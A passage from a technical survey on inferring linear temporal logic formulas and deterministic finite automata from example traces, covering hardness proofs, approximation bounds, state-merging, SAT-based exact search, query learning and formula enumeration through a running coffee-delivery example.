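A formula that uses only X and ∧ can only require certain letters at certain positions. The positive trace contains only a's, so each required letter must be an a. Only a test of position 4 rejects aaab, so the formula must include that test. The remaining choice is which of the first three positions to test. Testing position 1 rejects the traces of the elements in S₁, testing position 2 rejects those in S₂, and testing position 3 rejects those in S₃. The formula therefore rejects all the negative traces exactly when the sets for the chosen positions form a cover.

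The smallest formula that reaches position p and makes t tests has size p + 2(t − 1). Here the best choice is positions 1, 3 and 4, which gives a ∧ XX(a ∧ X a), of size 8. With ℓ sets, a cover by k of them exists if and only if some formula of size ℓ + 1 + 2k fits the sample. The difficulty lies in choosing which positions to test, because any given choice is trivial to check but 100 sets allow 2^100 choices.

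This construction can fail in a richer fragment. With G available, the formula G a, of size 2, fits all six traces. Mascle and colleagues therefore modify the sample. In the example, they would append ten a's to each trace, join all six into a block of 84 letters, and use eleven copies of the block as the new positive trace. Each new negative trace is the suffix of this long trace that starts where the corresponding old negative trace starts in the first block.

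Anything that is always true in the positive trace is now always true in its tails, so G no longer separates them. F no longer separates them either, because the block is repeated and a formula of size 10 or less cannot distinguish ten copies from eleven. ∨ does not help, because with a single positive trace one can keep an alternative that is true there and delete the other. The smallest formula still has size 8, although the traces have grown from 4 letters to between 854 and 924.

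### Naming the step that every failed run missed

Without X, a formula cannot refer to a specific position, but finding the smallest formula can still involve the same kind of choice. Suppose a successful run passes m checkpoints in order, and each failed run skips some of them. The formula F(c₁ ∧ F(c₂ ∧ …)) includes some of the checkpoints in order, and it rejects a failed run if it includes at least one that the run skipped. The smallest such formula includes as few checkpoints as possible while rejecting every failed run. Finding it is the *hitting set* problem, which is equivalent to set cover. A formula with r checkpoints has size 3r − 1, which is 5 for the coffee task.

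This version needs a letter for every checkpoint. Fijalkow and Lagarde observed that with two letters, formulas with F and ∧ can only check a trace's first letter and count how often it alternates between a and b, so the problem is almost trivial. A third letter makes it hard again. Mascle and colleagues replace each checkpoint with a long block abab…ab and separate the blocks with the letter c. If a failed run missed a checkpoint, the block for that checkpoint is two letters shorter. A formula has to include nearly all of the block's letters to detect the difference.

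With three checkpoints, the full blocks have 24 letters and the shortened ones 22. If naming one checkpoint is enough to catch every failure, some fitting formula has size 95. If two are necessary, every fitting formula has size at least 120, even when G, ∨ and negation are allowed. Anyone who can find the smallest formula can therefore tell whether one checkpoint is enough. The hard formulas are much longer than the coffee formula and grow with the number of checkpoints.

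### Coming close to the smallest formula

For X with ∧, a fast algorithm can guarantee a formula less than three times the minimum size. For each possible last position L, it repeatedly adds the test that rejects the most remaining negative traces, until none are left. The guarantee holds whichever tests it adds, because even a formula that tests every position up to L has size at most 3L − 2, while any formula that reaches position L has size at least L. On the six traces above, testing all four positions gives size 10 instead of 8. The greedy choice also guarantees a size within a factor of 1 + ln n of the minimum for n negative traces, but this is better than a factor of 3 only when n is at most seven.

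An *approximation scheme* could come within any chosen margin of the minimum, such as 1 per cent, in polynomial time. Mascle and colleagues prove that none exists for X with ∧ unless P = NP. Their proof encodes the problem of covering the edges of a graph with as few vertices as possible, which is hard to approximate even if every vertex has three edges. The best achievable approximation factor is still unknown.

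Fijalkow and Lagarde claimed that log n was the best possible factor for this fragment. Mascle and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, withdraw that claim. The original argument showed only that the number of tests is hard to approximate, but a formula's size also includes the distance to its last test, and that distance is never smaller than the number of tests.

For F with ∧ and an alphabet that can grow, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of (1 − ε) ln n for any ε > 0, unless P = NP. Here n is the number of negative traces, so ln n is about 7 for a thousand of them. For X with ∨, the method for X with ∧ gives a factor of twice the number of letters plus one. Mascle and colleagues report that nothing is known about how good a fast approximation can be for the other hard fragments.

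### Labels that contain several propositions

In *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023) prove, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that learning formulas in full LTL, including negation and "until", is NP-hard. They drop the assumption that only one proposition is true at a time. Their traces are infinite, each made up of a beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever.

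Each variable x becomes two propositions, x and x̄, where x̄ stands for "x is false". Every trace in the sample repeats a single label forever:

- For each clause, a positive trace repeats the set of its literals. The three labels are {x₁}, {x̄₁, x₂, x̄₃} and {x̄₂, x₃}.
- For each variable, a positive trace repeats both of its propositions, for example {x₁, x̄₁}.
- The single negative trace repeats the empty label.

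The task is to decide whether a formula with at most five distinct subformulas fits the examples. To distinguish {x₁, x̄₁} from the empty label, the formula must mention x₁ or x̄₁, and likewise for the other two variables. Five subformulas allow exactly three propositions and two connectives. One solution is x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, which corresponds to making all three variables true. Formulas with other connectives can also fit, such as (x₁ ⇔ x₂) ⇒ x₃. Most of the proof shows how to extract a satisfying assignment from any such formula, however it combines its propositions.

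Nothing changes over time within these traces, so X, F and G have no effect, and φ U ψ is equivalent to ψ. The sample is hard to learn from even though it contains no temporal pattern.

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) strengthen the result in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*. They consider fourteen binary operators, ten logical and four temporal, and show that allowing unlimited use of any one of them makes the problem NP-complete, whichever of negation, X, F and G are also available. Either ∨ or "until" alone is therefore enough. Mascle and colleagues study traces with only one true proposition at each moment. In that setting, the problem is easy with ∨ alone, because the first moment of each trace determines which propositions the formula needs, and they leave the case of "until" open.

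The same hardness holds for two *branching-time* logics, which describe all the possible futures of a system instead of a single run. Each example is therefore a whole system, represented as a graph of states. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express that something happens on some path or on every path through the graph. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that a group of agents can make something happen, whatever the other agents do.

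If the number of binary operators has a limit fixed in advance, the smallest LTL formula can be found in polynomial time, with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. Under the same limit, the problem for CTL remains NP-complete if X is available and takes polynomial time if it is not. In LTL, chains of X, F and G collapse, as in the easy fragments above. In CTL, each "next" can mean "after some step" or "after every step", so a chain of k of them can take 2^k forms. For ATL with two agents, the problem remains NP-complete even without X if both F and G are available, but takes polynomial time with only one of them.

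The difficulty of inferring an LTL formula therefore comes from the number of places where the formula joins two parts, and the coffee formula has one such place.

### How large the smallest formula can be

A program that tries formulas in order of size needs a stopping condition, because some samples have no solution in a given fragment. For example, no negation-free formula built from X, F, G, ∧ and ∨ accepts ab and rejects abb, because any such formula that is true of a trace stays true when the last letter is repeated. This problem does not arise for automata, since the prefix tree fits every sample in which no trace is marked both positive and negative.

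Bordais and Neider (2025), in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*, derive a formula size beyond which the search can stop, for many logics. They measure size as the number of distinct subformulas and assign each formula a *semantic value*, which records everything about it that matters for the sample. For a sample of finite traces, this can be the list of its truth values at every position of every trace. If two subformulas of a fitting formula have the same value, replacing the larger with the smaller gives a formula that still fits. In a smallest fitting formula, therefore, all subformulas have different values, so its size cannot exceed the number of possible values. The coffee sample has 15 positions across all its traces, which allows 2^15 = 32,768 values. If no formula up to that size fits the sample, no larger formula fits it either.

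This limit is exponential in the length of the sample, but the actual value is far lower for many logics. Full LTL has a memorising formula of polynomial size, even for infinite traces that end in loops. If two such traces differ, they do so within a number of steps no greater than the combined length of their descriptions, so Neider and Gavran's tests for pairs of traces stay short.

Mascle and colleagues prove that, on finite traces, the size of the smallest formula consistent with the examples has a polynomial upper bound in all 32 fragments they study. For formulas with X, F, G and ∧, this size is less than nℓ(ℓ + 3), where n is the number of negative traces and ℓ is the length of the longest trace. With ten negative traces and a maximum length of 20, the bound is 4,600. For formulas with X, F, G and ∨, the bound is n(7ℓ³ + 2), where n is the number of positive traces. With ten positive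 traces and the same maximum length, it is 560,020. These polynomial bounds place the problem in NP for every fragment.

When traces loop, small fragments of LTL can require much larger formulas. Suppose the only operator is X, and take six positive traces with loops of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 labels, where p is true only at the end of each loop. In the one negative trace, p is never true. A fitting formula must reach a label where all six loops end together, and the first is label 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 30,030. The smallest formula has size 30,030, although the whole sample contains only 42 labels. If F were allowed, F p would be enough. Bordais and Neider find a fragment of LTL on such traces for which a lower bound almost matches their general upper bound, so no much better upper bound can cover every fragment.

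### Which results for automata carry over

Learning formulas and learning automata are both NP-hard, but the proofs differ. The ring automaton in Lingg and colleagues' proof counts in a cycle, which no LTLf formula can do, so the hardness of finding that ring does not show that formulas are hard to learn. The proofs for formulas rely on covering problems instead.

For the fragment with only X and ∧, an algorithm approximates the smallest formula within a factor of 3, so Pitt and Warmuth's theorem against approximating the smallest DFA does not carry over to every fragment. Full LTLf contains all Boolean formulas, because a trace can consist of a single label with many propositions. Kearns and Valiant's result about prediction therefore applies to it: if RSA is secure, no fast learner can predict the verdicts of every hidden LTLf formula of moderate size. A fast algorithm that always found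 a formula at most polynomially larger than the smallest would be such a learner, because a short formula that fits enough independent examples also predicts new ones well. Full LTLf therefore has no such approximation algorithm under the same assumption.

Small formulas are easier to learn than small DFAs when the alphabet is large. Finding a consistent two-state DFA is NP-hard if the alphabet can grow, because the DFA needs a transition from each state for every letter. A formula whose syntax tree has k nodes contains at most (k + 1)/2 propositions. For any fixed k, a program can therefore try every formula up to that size in time polynomial in the sample size and the number of propositions. With ten propositions, a two-state DFA has 2,048 transitions, while a formula of size 5 contains at most three propositions.

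## How algorithms infer automata and how many states they reach

The hardness proofs rely on specially constructed samples. For samples from real logs or random machines, people use three kinds of algorithm. State merging makes a series of quick decisions about which states of the prefix tree to combine, and usually cannot prove that the resulting machine is the smallest. Exact search uses a SAT solver to find a machine and prove that it is the smallest, but may take exponential time. Query learning gets more data by asking a teacher.

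All three can run on the coffee task. In the sample from the first section, the positive trace is ∅ c ∅ ∅ o, and the negative traces are ∅, ∅ o, ∅ ∅ o and ∅ c ∅ ∅. The prefix tree has nine nodes, and the smallest consistent DFA has three states.

### Folding the prefix tree

A state-merging algorithm can merge two nodes of the tree if no continuation leads from one to a positive mark and from the other to a negative mark. If the merged state has two transitions with the same label, the algorithm merges their targets too, and repeats this until the machine is deterministic. If this would merge a positive node with a negative one, the algorithm cancels the whole merge.

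RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992, works outwards from the root in a fixed order and keeps the first merge that succeeds. On the coffee tree, it takes these steps:

1. The root merges with ∅. The new state has a loop on the label ∅, which draws in the node ∅ ∅ and forces ∅ o and ∅ ∅ o together. All marks agree, and this state becomes q0.
2. The node ∅ c cannot merge with q0, because the positive ∅ c ∅ ∅ o would then share a state with the negative ∅ o. It becomes a second state, q1.
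3. The node ∅ o merges with q0, so reaching the office without coffee changes nothing.
4. The node ∅ c ∅ cannot merge with q0 either. It merges with q1 and brings ∅ c ∅ ∅ along.
5. The node ∅ c ∅ ∅ o is positive, while q0 and q1 both contain negative nodes, so it becomes q2.

The result is the coffee machine, except for transitions that never appear in the sample, such as those after delivery. The procedure takes polynomial time on any sample.

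An early mistake is serious because each merge restricts all later ones. In *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998) describe how right or wrong decisions snowball. Price's *evidence-driven state merging* (EDSM) addresses this by making the best-supported merge first. A merge's score is the number of marks it tests, calculated by subtracting one from the number of marks in each group of nodes that end up together and adding the results.

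The coffee sample is too small for this to help, because seven merges tie for the best score of 1. One of them joins ∅ o with ∅ c ∅ ∅, which treats visiting the office as equivalent to fetching coffee. This merge can also lead to a three-state machine that fits all five traces, but that machine accepts traces in which the agent reaches the office twice without coffee.

### Samples that guarantee the smallest machine

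A sample is *characteristic* of a DFA, for a given algorithm, if the algorithm returns that DFA from the sample and still does so when more examples that agree with the DFA are added. RPNI has characteristic samples of polynomial size, from which it finds the smallest DFA in polynomial time.

*Saturation Problems for Families of Automata* (2025) describes what such a sample contains for a closely related algorithm. Given one trace leading to each state, the sample must separate every two states by a continuation that gives them opposite verdicts. It must also separate the target of every transition from every other state. For n states and m labels, this makes n(n − 1)/2 + mn(n − 1) separations. The coffee machine needs 21 with the three labels ∅, c and o, and a machine with 20 states and 256 labels needs 97,470. One trace can contribute to many separations, but every transition must appear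 in the data, and the larger machine has 5,120.

This condition depends on the unknown DFA, so nobody can check it beforehand. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's 1973 merging algorithm relies on a checkable condition, that the sample is *complete*, meaning it includes the verdict on every trace up to a certain length. With the nine labels that can occur on the office grid, a complete sample up to length five has 66,430 traces. Dumitru and colleagues review weaker versions of completeness. The weakest, which Zhang introduced in 2020, still allows a polynomial-time algorithm if the sample is also prefix-closed.

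Recorded behaviour seldom meets any of these conditions. *FlexFringe* (2022), which describes a state-merging tool for software logs, notes that logs often lack negative traces because they contain only executions that occurred. The tool therefore learns probabilistic automata, using statistical tests to decide which states to merge. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* notes that collecting examples of undesirable behaviour is unrealistic for self-driving cars. A competent agent also tends to repeat a few efficient routes, which leaves most transitions unseen. Soubki and Heinz (2023) benchmarked state merging and got worse results than the theoretical guarantees had led them to expect.

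### The Abbadingo competition

Lang and Pearlmutter designed the Abbadingo One competition to test how well algorithms could infer DFAs from incomplete samples. They generated random DFAs with about 64, 128, 256 and 512 states over a two-letter alphabet, and published a sparse, a medium and a dense training set for each size. The sets ranged from 1,521 strings for the smallest DFA to 87,500 for the largest. Even the largest set covered only about 2 per cent of the strings up to the maximum length.

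Contestants had to classify 1,800 further strings with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The server reported only whether they had reached that threshold, so they could not tune their programs on the test. They did not have to submit an automaton or show that theirs was the smallest.

They solved nine of the twelve problems, leaving three sparse ones unsolved. Price's EDSM solved the 512-state problem with 60,000 strings, and Hugues Juillé solved the sparsest 64-state problem by adding a search over EDSM's first few decisions.

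Lang and colleagues later ran EDSM on 100 new random instances of each kind. It failed abruptly when the training data became too sparse. For 512-state automata, the median error was one string in 2,300 with 60,000 training strings, but one in two, no better than guessing, with 32,500.

Price explains the threshold with a calculation. Inferring a 64-state machine over two letters takes at most 65 merges. If each comparison of two marks has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, ten comparisons per merge give a probability of about 93 per cent that all 65 are correct. In the three 64-state problems, the best first merges had scores of 19, 13 and 5, and plain EDSM could solve only the first two.

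A comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge only because about half the states of a random machine accept. In a task like fetching coffee, most marks are negative, so they agree whether or not the merge is right. If a comparison exposes a wrong merge only 5 per cent of the time, the same confidence requires about 135 comparisons instead of ten. The 512-state result is therefore weak evidence about task machines of that size.

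### Exact search with a SAT solver

In 2009, Heule and Verwer, in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, turned the search for a DFA with n states into a Boolean formula. They treat the n states as colours for the nodes of the prefix tree. All nodes with the same colour merge into one state. The formula has three kinds of variable:

- x(v, i) is true if node v has colour i.
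- y(a, i, j) is true if label a leads from state i to state j.
- z(i) is true if state i accepts.

The main constraints are clauses that join variables or their negations with "or":

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x(v, 1) ∨ … ∨ x(v, n) | Every node has a colour. |
| ¬x(v, i) ∨ z(i), for each positive node v | The state of a positive node accepts. |
| ¬x(v, i) ∨ ¬z(i), for each negative node v | The state of a negative node rejects. |
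| ¬x(u, i) ∨ ¬x(v, j) ∨ y(a, i, j), where a leads from u to v in the tree | Every step in the tree is a transition of the machine. |
| ¬y(a, i, h) ∨ ¬y(a, i, j), for h < j | A label leads from a state to only one next state. |

With two colours, the coffee sample has no solution. The positive node needs an accepting state, so all four negative nodes must share the other state, state 1. The step from ∅ to ∅ o then makes y(o, 1, 1) true, and the step from ∅ c ∅ ∅ to ∅ c ∅ ∅ o makes y(o, 1, 2) true, but the last kind of clause forbids both from being true. With three colours, the solver finds a machine, which may be the coffee machine or the one that accepts two visits to the office, because both satisfy every clause.

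Like Neider and Gavran's program for temporal formulas, this one raises n until it finds a solution, and its failure at n − 1 proves the machine is the smallest.

For n states, m labels and a tree with V nodes, there are nV + mn² + n variables and roughly n²V + mn³/2 clauses. In the table, the first row is the coffee sample, and the other rows assume that every node has a mark.

| States | Labels | Tree nodes | Variables | Clauses |
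|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 57 | 123 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,000 | 10,210 | 111,800 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,000 | 20,820 | 428,200 |
| 10 | 2 | 10,000 | 100,210 | 1,110,800 |
| 10 | 256 | 1,000 | 35,610 | 226,100 |

Without the y and z variables, the number of clauses would grow with the square of the tree size, to about a hundred million for the second row. SAT solvers can easily read the compact formulas. They spend their time searching for a solution or proving that none exists, and a larger formula does not always take longer to solve. Heule and Verwer added redundant clauses listing pairs of nodes that cannot merge. These and some smaller additions made the formulas about four times as large, but gave the best times on the hardest problems.

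### Symmetry breaking

The numbering of the states is arbitrary, so every machine appears in the search up to n! times, which is 3,628,800 for ten states. This is most wasteful when no n-state solution exists, because the solver may have to refute the same attempt under every numbering.

Heule and Verwer reduce this repetition by looking for a *clique*, a set of nodes no two of which can merge. These nodes must all have different colours, so the program can fix their colours in advance. In the coffee tree, the nodes ∅, ∅ c ∅ ∅ and ∅ c ∅ ∅ o form a clique of three, and fixing their colours leaves only one of the six numberings. In larger problems, the clique usually has fewer nodes than the machine has states, so some repetition remains.

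*Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) removes all the symmetry that comes from renumbering states. It adds clauses that force the solver to number states in the order that a breadth-first search from the initial state reaches them, following labels in a fixed order. Each machine whose states are all reachable then has exactly one valid numbering. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts the idea to automata whose edges carry formulas over several propositions instead of single letters.

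Ulyantsev and colleagues tested the clique and breadth-first methods on random machines over a two-letter alphabet, with 50 strings per state and a one-hour limit. The clique method solved fewer than half of the 14-state instances, while the breadth-first method solved at least half of the 20-state instances, in 903 seconds on average.

### How many states exact search reaches

*DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) shrinks the prefix tree before calling the solver. It merges two nodes only if they have the same recorded continuations and either share a mark or are both unmarked. These merges lose no information, so the final machine is still provably the smallest. At 16 states, the average tree shrinks from about 2,200 nodes to about 730.

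They compared their tool with DFA-Inductor, which grew out of work by Ulyantsev and colleagues. For each size, they generated 100 samples from random machines over two letters, with 50 strings per state, and set a 20-minute limit.

| States | Strings | DFA-Inductor, solved | DFAMiner, solved | DFAMiner, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 18 s |
| 12 | 600 | 96% | 100% | 144 s |
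| 13 | 650 | 74% | 99% | 390 s |
| 14 | 700 | 19% | 76% | 810 s |
| 15 | 750 | 6% | 37% | 1,060 s |
| 16 | 800 | 1% | 4% | 1,168 s |

These figures are for whichever of DFAMiner's two variants did better on most of the larger sizes. Between 10 and 13 states, each additional state nearly triples the time. DFAMiner is about three times as fast as DFA-Inductor, so it can handle about one more state in the same time. At this rate, a solver ten times faster could handle about two more.

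These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ulyantsev and colleagues, who reached 20 states eight years earlier with the same number of strings per state. Their averages may leave out unsolved instances, and their time limit was three times as long, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The samples probably differed in other ways, such as string length.

The number of states a solver can reach depends on the kind of sample. Heule and Verwer solved every problem in a well-known collection of random machines with up to 21 states, with a limit of about five minutes per problem. The samples in that collection are long runs with a verdict after every letter. A solver can exclude many more merges when it knows the verdict at every node, as it does when rewards are visible.

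A large sample can be manageable if it is regular enough to compress. Dell'Erba and colleagues also used DFAMiner to find small automata for solving parity games, which are infinite games on graphs. With six letters, the sample contained about 43 billion words, but the compressed tree had only about 4,000 nodes, and the resulting DFA had nine states. They had to add constraints specific to these games, and generating the words became the bottleneck.

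Errors in the marks are much more damaging. Ulyantsev and colleagues allow for them by adding a variable for each mark that indicates whether it may be wrong, and by limiting the number of errors. They timed proofs that no machine of a given size fits a sample from a machine with one more state. With 1 per cent of the marks wrong, the proof took 12 seconds for five states and 995 seconds for seven. With 2 per cent wrong, the program solved fewer than half of the seven-state instances within 30 minutes.

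A machine proven to be the smallest that fits a sample may not be the only one of that size. Ulyantsev and colleagues searched for all the smallest machines that fit samples from random ten-state DFAs. With 50 strings per sample, 99 out of 100 samples had more than one smallest machine. That number fell to 43 with 100 strings and 12 with 250.

*Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) presents a tool that searches for several small DFAs to use together in place of a single DFA. The tool solved every benchmark with an alphabet of two or four letters but only 783 of 1,210 with ten letters, and no solution had more than ten states.

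### What a teacher provides

Angluin's algorithm, L*, sends its teacher *membership queries* about single traces and *equivalence queries* about whole machines. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) describes a modern version. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each trace under study and a column for each continuation. Each cell holds the verdict on the trace formed by appending the column's continuation to the row's trace. Two traces with different rows must lead to different states.

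In the coffee task, with labels ∅, c and o, the table starts with only the empty continuation. The traces ε, ∅, c and o are all negative, so their rows are identical. The algorithm proposes a machine with one rejecting state, and the teacher can refute it with the positive trace ∅ c ∅ ∅ o.

The algorithm learns from this counterexample by replacing longer and longer prefixes with the trace that represents the state each prefix supposedly reaches, here ε. Removing the first ∅ leaves c ∅ ∅ o, which is still positive. Removing c as well leaves ∅ ∅ o, which is negative. The machine therefore wrongly assigns c and ε to the same state, and the continuation ∅ ∅ o distinguishes them. Even in a long counterexample, a binary search needs few queries to find where the result changes from positive to negative.

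With ∅ ∅ o as a second column, c has a new row, and so does c o. The rows of the three states are:

| Trace | Verdict now | Verdict after ∅ ∅ o | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | negative | negative | no coffee |
| c | negative | positive | coffee in hand |
| c o | positive | positive | delivered |

Adding any label to one of these traces gives a trace with one of the same three rows, which determines every transition. The second proposal is correct. The whole run takes 20 membership queries and two equivalence queries. It also shows what happens after delivery, which the five recorded traces left undetermined.

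L* needs no search because it can fill every cell of its table by asking membership queries. Equal rows then define the states, and the algorithm adds a state only after proving that it differs from all the others. It makes on the order of mn² + n log ℓ membership queries for n states, m labels and counterexamples of length up to ℓ. For 20 states and 256 labels, that is about 100,000 queries. A program can answer them quickly, but a person who needs five seconds for each would take about 140 hours.

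### When many automata are acceptable

A teacher may allow either classification for some traces. For example, an engineer describing a software bug needs a DFA that accepts the inputs that trigger the bug and rejects other valid inputs, but it may accept or reject invalid inputs. The aim is to find the smallest DFA that *separates* two sets of traces, accepting every trace in one and rejecting every trace in the other.

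Finding the smallest automaton becomes hard again when the table has unknown entries. A row with the entries "positive, unknown" is compatible with both "positive, positive" and "positive, negative", which are not compatible with each other. The algorithm therefore has to choose which rows to group, as in graph colouring.

*An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, May 2026) presents an algorithm that combines queries with exact search. The algorithm stores the answers in a tree and looks for nodes that must belong to different states, which gives a lower bound on the number of states, n. When it runs out of useful membership queries, it uses an SMT solver, an extension of a SAT solver, to search for a DFA with at most n states that fits the tree. If none exists, the algorithm increases n by one. Otherwise the teacher approves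 the DFA or returns a counterexample.

In one example, the DFA must accept all words with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, and reject all words of odd length. The smallest DFA that accepts exactly the first set has four states, but two states are enough to separate the sets, because the DFA only has to check whether the length is even. The algorithm finds this two-state DFA after one wrong proposal.

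Laumen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,900 problems from random machines with 4 to 23 states over two letters. The teacher had verdicts for only 20 random strings of length 30 and their prefixes, and answered "don't care" to everything else. Within 200 seconds per problem, the algorithm solved 1,805, compared with 1,073 for an earlier method based on L*. It solved all the problems with up to 15 states and 54 of the 95 with 23 states. On most problems, the solver took more than 95 per cent of the running time. A later version of Heule and Verwer's program solved all the problems with up to 21 states within the same time limit, but it had all the data from the start.

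The algorithm also produced DFAs describing bugs in control software for ASML's chip-making machines. On 26 of 27 benchmarks, it was faster than an earlier method that used RPNI to find a small DFA without guaranteeing the smallest. In one case, the time fell from more than five hours to 75 seconds, and the DFA shrank from nine states to four. All the new DFAs have between two and six states. Random tests replaced the perfect teacher, which was unavailable, so the algorithm can accept an incorrect DFA if the tests miss a counterexample.

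Nobody knows whether a polynomial number of queries is always enough to find a separating DFA with this kind of teacher. If the teacher also answered equivalence queries about each set, a learner could first infer a DFA for each set with polynomially many queries. But it would then have to use these two possibly large DFAs to find the smallest DFA that separates the sets, which is again NP-hard.

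Stan and colleagues drop the requirement that the machine be the smallest. They accept any *invariant*, a set of system states that proves a system safe. Their algorithm still calls a SAT solver to fill the gaps in the table, because the entries must be consistent with one another and with all the teacher's answers.

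## What it costs to enumerate temporal formulas

A program that infers automata can raise the number of states until some automaton fits the sample. A program that infers formulas can raise the formula size in the same way, and the computation it needs then depends on how many formulas there are of each size.

### Counting formulas by size

A formula of size 1 is a single proposition. Every larger formula has an operator at the root of its syntax tree. Below a unary operator, such as X or ¬, there is one formula that is one node smaller. Below a binary operator, such as ∧ or U, there are two formulas whose sizes add up to one less than the total. Let f(k) be the number of formulas of size k over p propositions, u unary operators and b binary operators. Then:

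- f(1) = p
- f(k + 1) = u · f(k) + b · Σ f(i) · f(j), where the sum runs over all i, j ≥ 1 with i + j = k.

Two propositions, four unary operators (¬, X, F and G) and three binary operators (∧, ∨ and U) give f(2) = 4 · 2 = 8 and f(3) = 4 · 8 + 3 · (2 · 2) = 44. At size 4, the arguments of a binary operator have sizes 1 and 2 in either order, so f(4) = 4 · 44 + 3 · (2 · 8 + 8 · 2) = 272.

| Size | 2 propositions | 10 propositions |
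|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 44 | 460 |
| 4 | 272 | 4,240 |
| 5 | 1,808 | 49,360 |
| 6 | 12,608 | 562,240 |
| 7 | 90,992 | 6,862,960 |
| 8 | 673,856 | 84,735,040 |

The coffee formula, F(c ∧ F o), is one of 1,808 formulas of size 5 over two propositions, which can all be checked almost instantly. For large formulas, each additional node multiplies the count by about u + 2√(bp), where u is the number of unary operators, b the number of binary operators and p the number of possible leaves. This factor is 8.9 for two propositions and 15 for ten. At size 15, there are 1.2 trillion formulas over two propositions. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) leaves out "until" and estimates that the number of formulas of size k grows roughly as 7^k. The expression above gives the same rate for three unary operators,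 two binary operators and two possible leaves.

Adding propositions increases the number of formulas to enumerate less than adding nodes does. A formula of size 8 has at most four leaves, so doubling the number of propositions multiplies the number of formulas of that size by at most 16.

Many of these formulas are redundant. FF c means the same as F c, and c ∧ o means the same as o ∧ c. Other pairs differ in meaning but agree on every trace in the sample. The tools differ mainly in how they avoid this redundancy and in what they give up to reach larger formulas.

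### Encoding the search for a SAT solver

Neider and Gavran leave the search to a SAT solver. For a given n, their program writes a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when some temporal formula with n distinct subformulas fits the sample. Each subformula is a node with a number from 1 to n, and its children have smaller numbers. The whole formula is node n, and node 1 is always a proposition. There are three groups of variables:

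- x(i, λ) is true if node i carries λ, which is an operator or a proposition.
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right child of node i.
- y(i, t), with a separate set for each trace, is true if the subformula at node i is true at position t of the trace.

The first clauses, which concern syntax, require every node to have exactly one operator or proposition, and every node except the first to have exactly one left and one right child. The program ignores any child that the node's operator does not use.

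The other clauses define the y variables according to the operators' meanings. If node i is labeled ∧ and has children j and j′, then y(i, t) must equal y(j, t) ∧ y(j′, t) at every position t. If it is labeled X and has child j, then y(i, t) must equal y(j, t + 1). The variable y(n, 1) must be true for every positive trace and false for every negative one.

For the coffee formula and the positive trace ∅ c ∅ ∅ o, a solution contains these truth values:

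| Node | Subformula | ∅ | c | ∅ | ∅ | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | F o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | c ∧ F o | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | F(c ∧ F o) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Node 5 is true at the first position, as a positive trace requires. On the negative trace ∅ ∅ o, it is false at all three positions.

The program raises n one step at a time, so the first formula it finds is a smallest one. A user can then exclude that formula and ask for another of the same size, or add clauses that restrict the shape of the answer.

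For n = 5, the coffee sample needs only 145 variables. Of these, 50 are x variables, one for each pairing of a node with one of the two propositions or eight operators (Neider and Gavran include implication). Another 20 encode the children, and the remaining 75 are y variables, one for each node at each of the sample's 15 positions. Numbering the nodes creates duplicates, as numbering automaton states does. The coffee formula has three valid numberings, because c can come before o, between o and F o, or after both.

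The encoding grows faster with the length of the traces than with their number. For each position, the clauses for φ U ψ have to list every later position where ψ might be true and all the positions in between where φ must hold. Neider and Gavran bound the size of the encoding by a term that grows with n³ and with the sum of the cubes of the trace lengths. Doubling the number of traces doubles this bound, while doubling their length multiplies it by eight.

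The program was tested on 192 samples generated from common specification patterns, each with 50 to 5,000 positions in total. It frequently timed out on samples with more than about 2,000 positions, or 200 traces of 10 positions each.

Their second algorithm handles larger samples but doesn't guarantee the smallest formula. It runs the SAT search on small subsets of the sample, by default with three positive and three negative traces, until the resulting formulas together separate every positive trace from every negative one. A standard decision-tree learner then combines these formulas into one that fits the whole sample. The algorithm finished on all 192 samples, averaging 21 seconds each. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the smallest ones, although about 70 per cent were the same size. Often the search on one small subset found the formula that had been used to generate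 the whole sample.

Neider and Roy report that later solver-based tools use similar encodings. One, by Riener, lists the possible formula shapes in advance, which divides the search into separate problems that could run in parallel. Neider and Roy attribute the limited reach of these tools to the solvers, whose search methods are not designed for temporal formulas.

### Storing truth values as bits

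The alternative is to build formulas directly, from small to large. *LTL learning on GPUs* (Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, 2024) does this on graphics processors, which can evaluate many formulas at once. Bathie and colleagues explain the method and reimplement it for ordinary processors.

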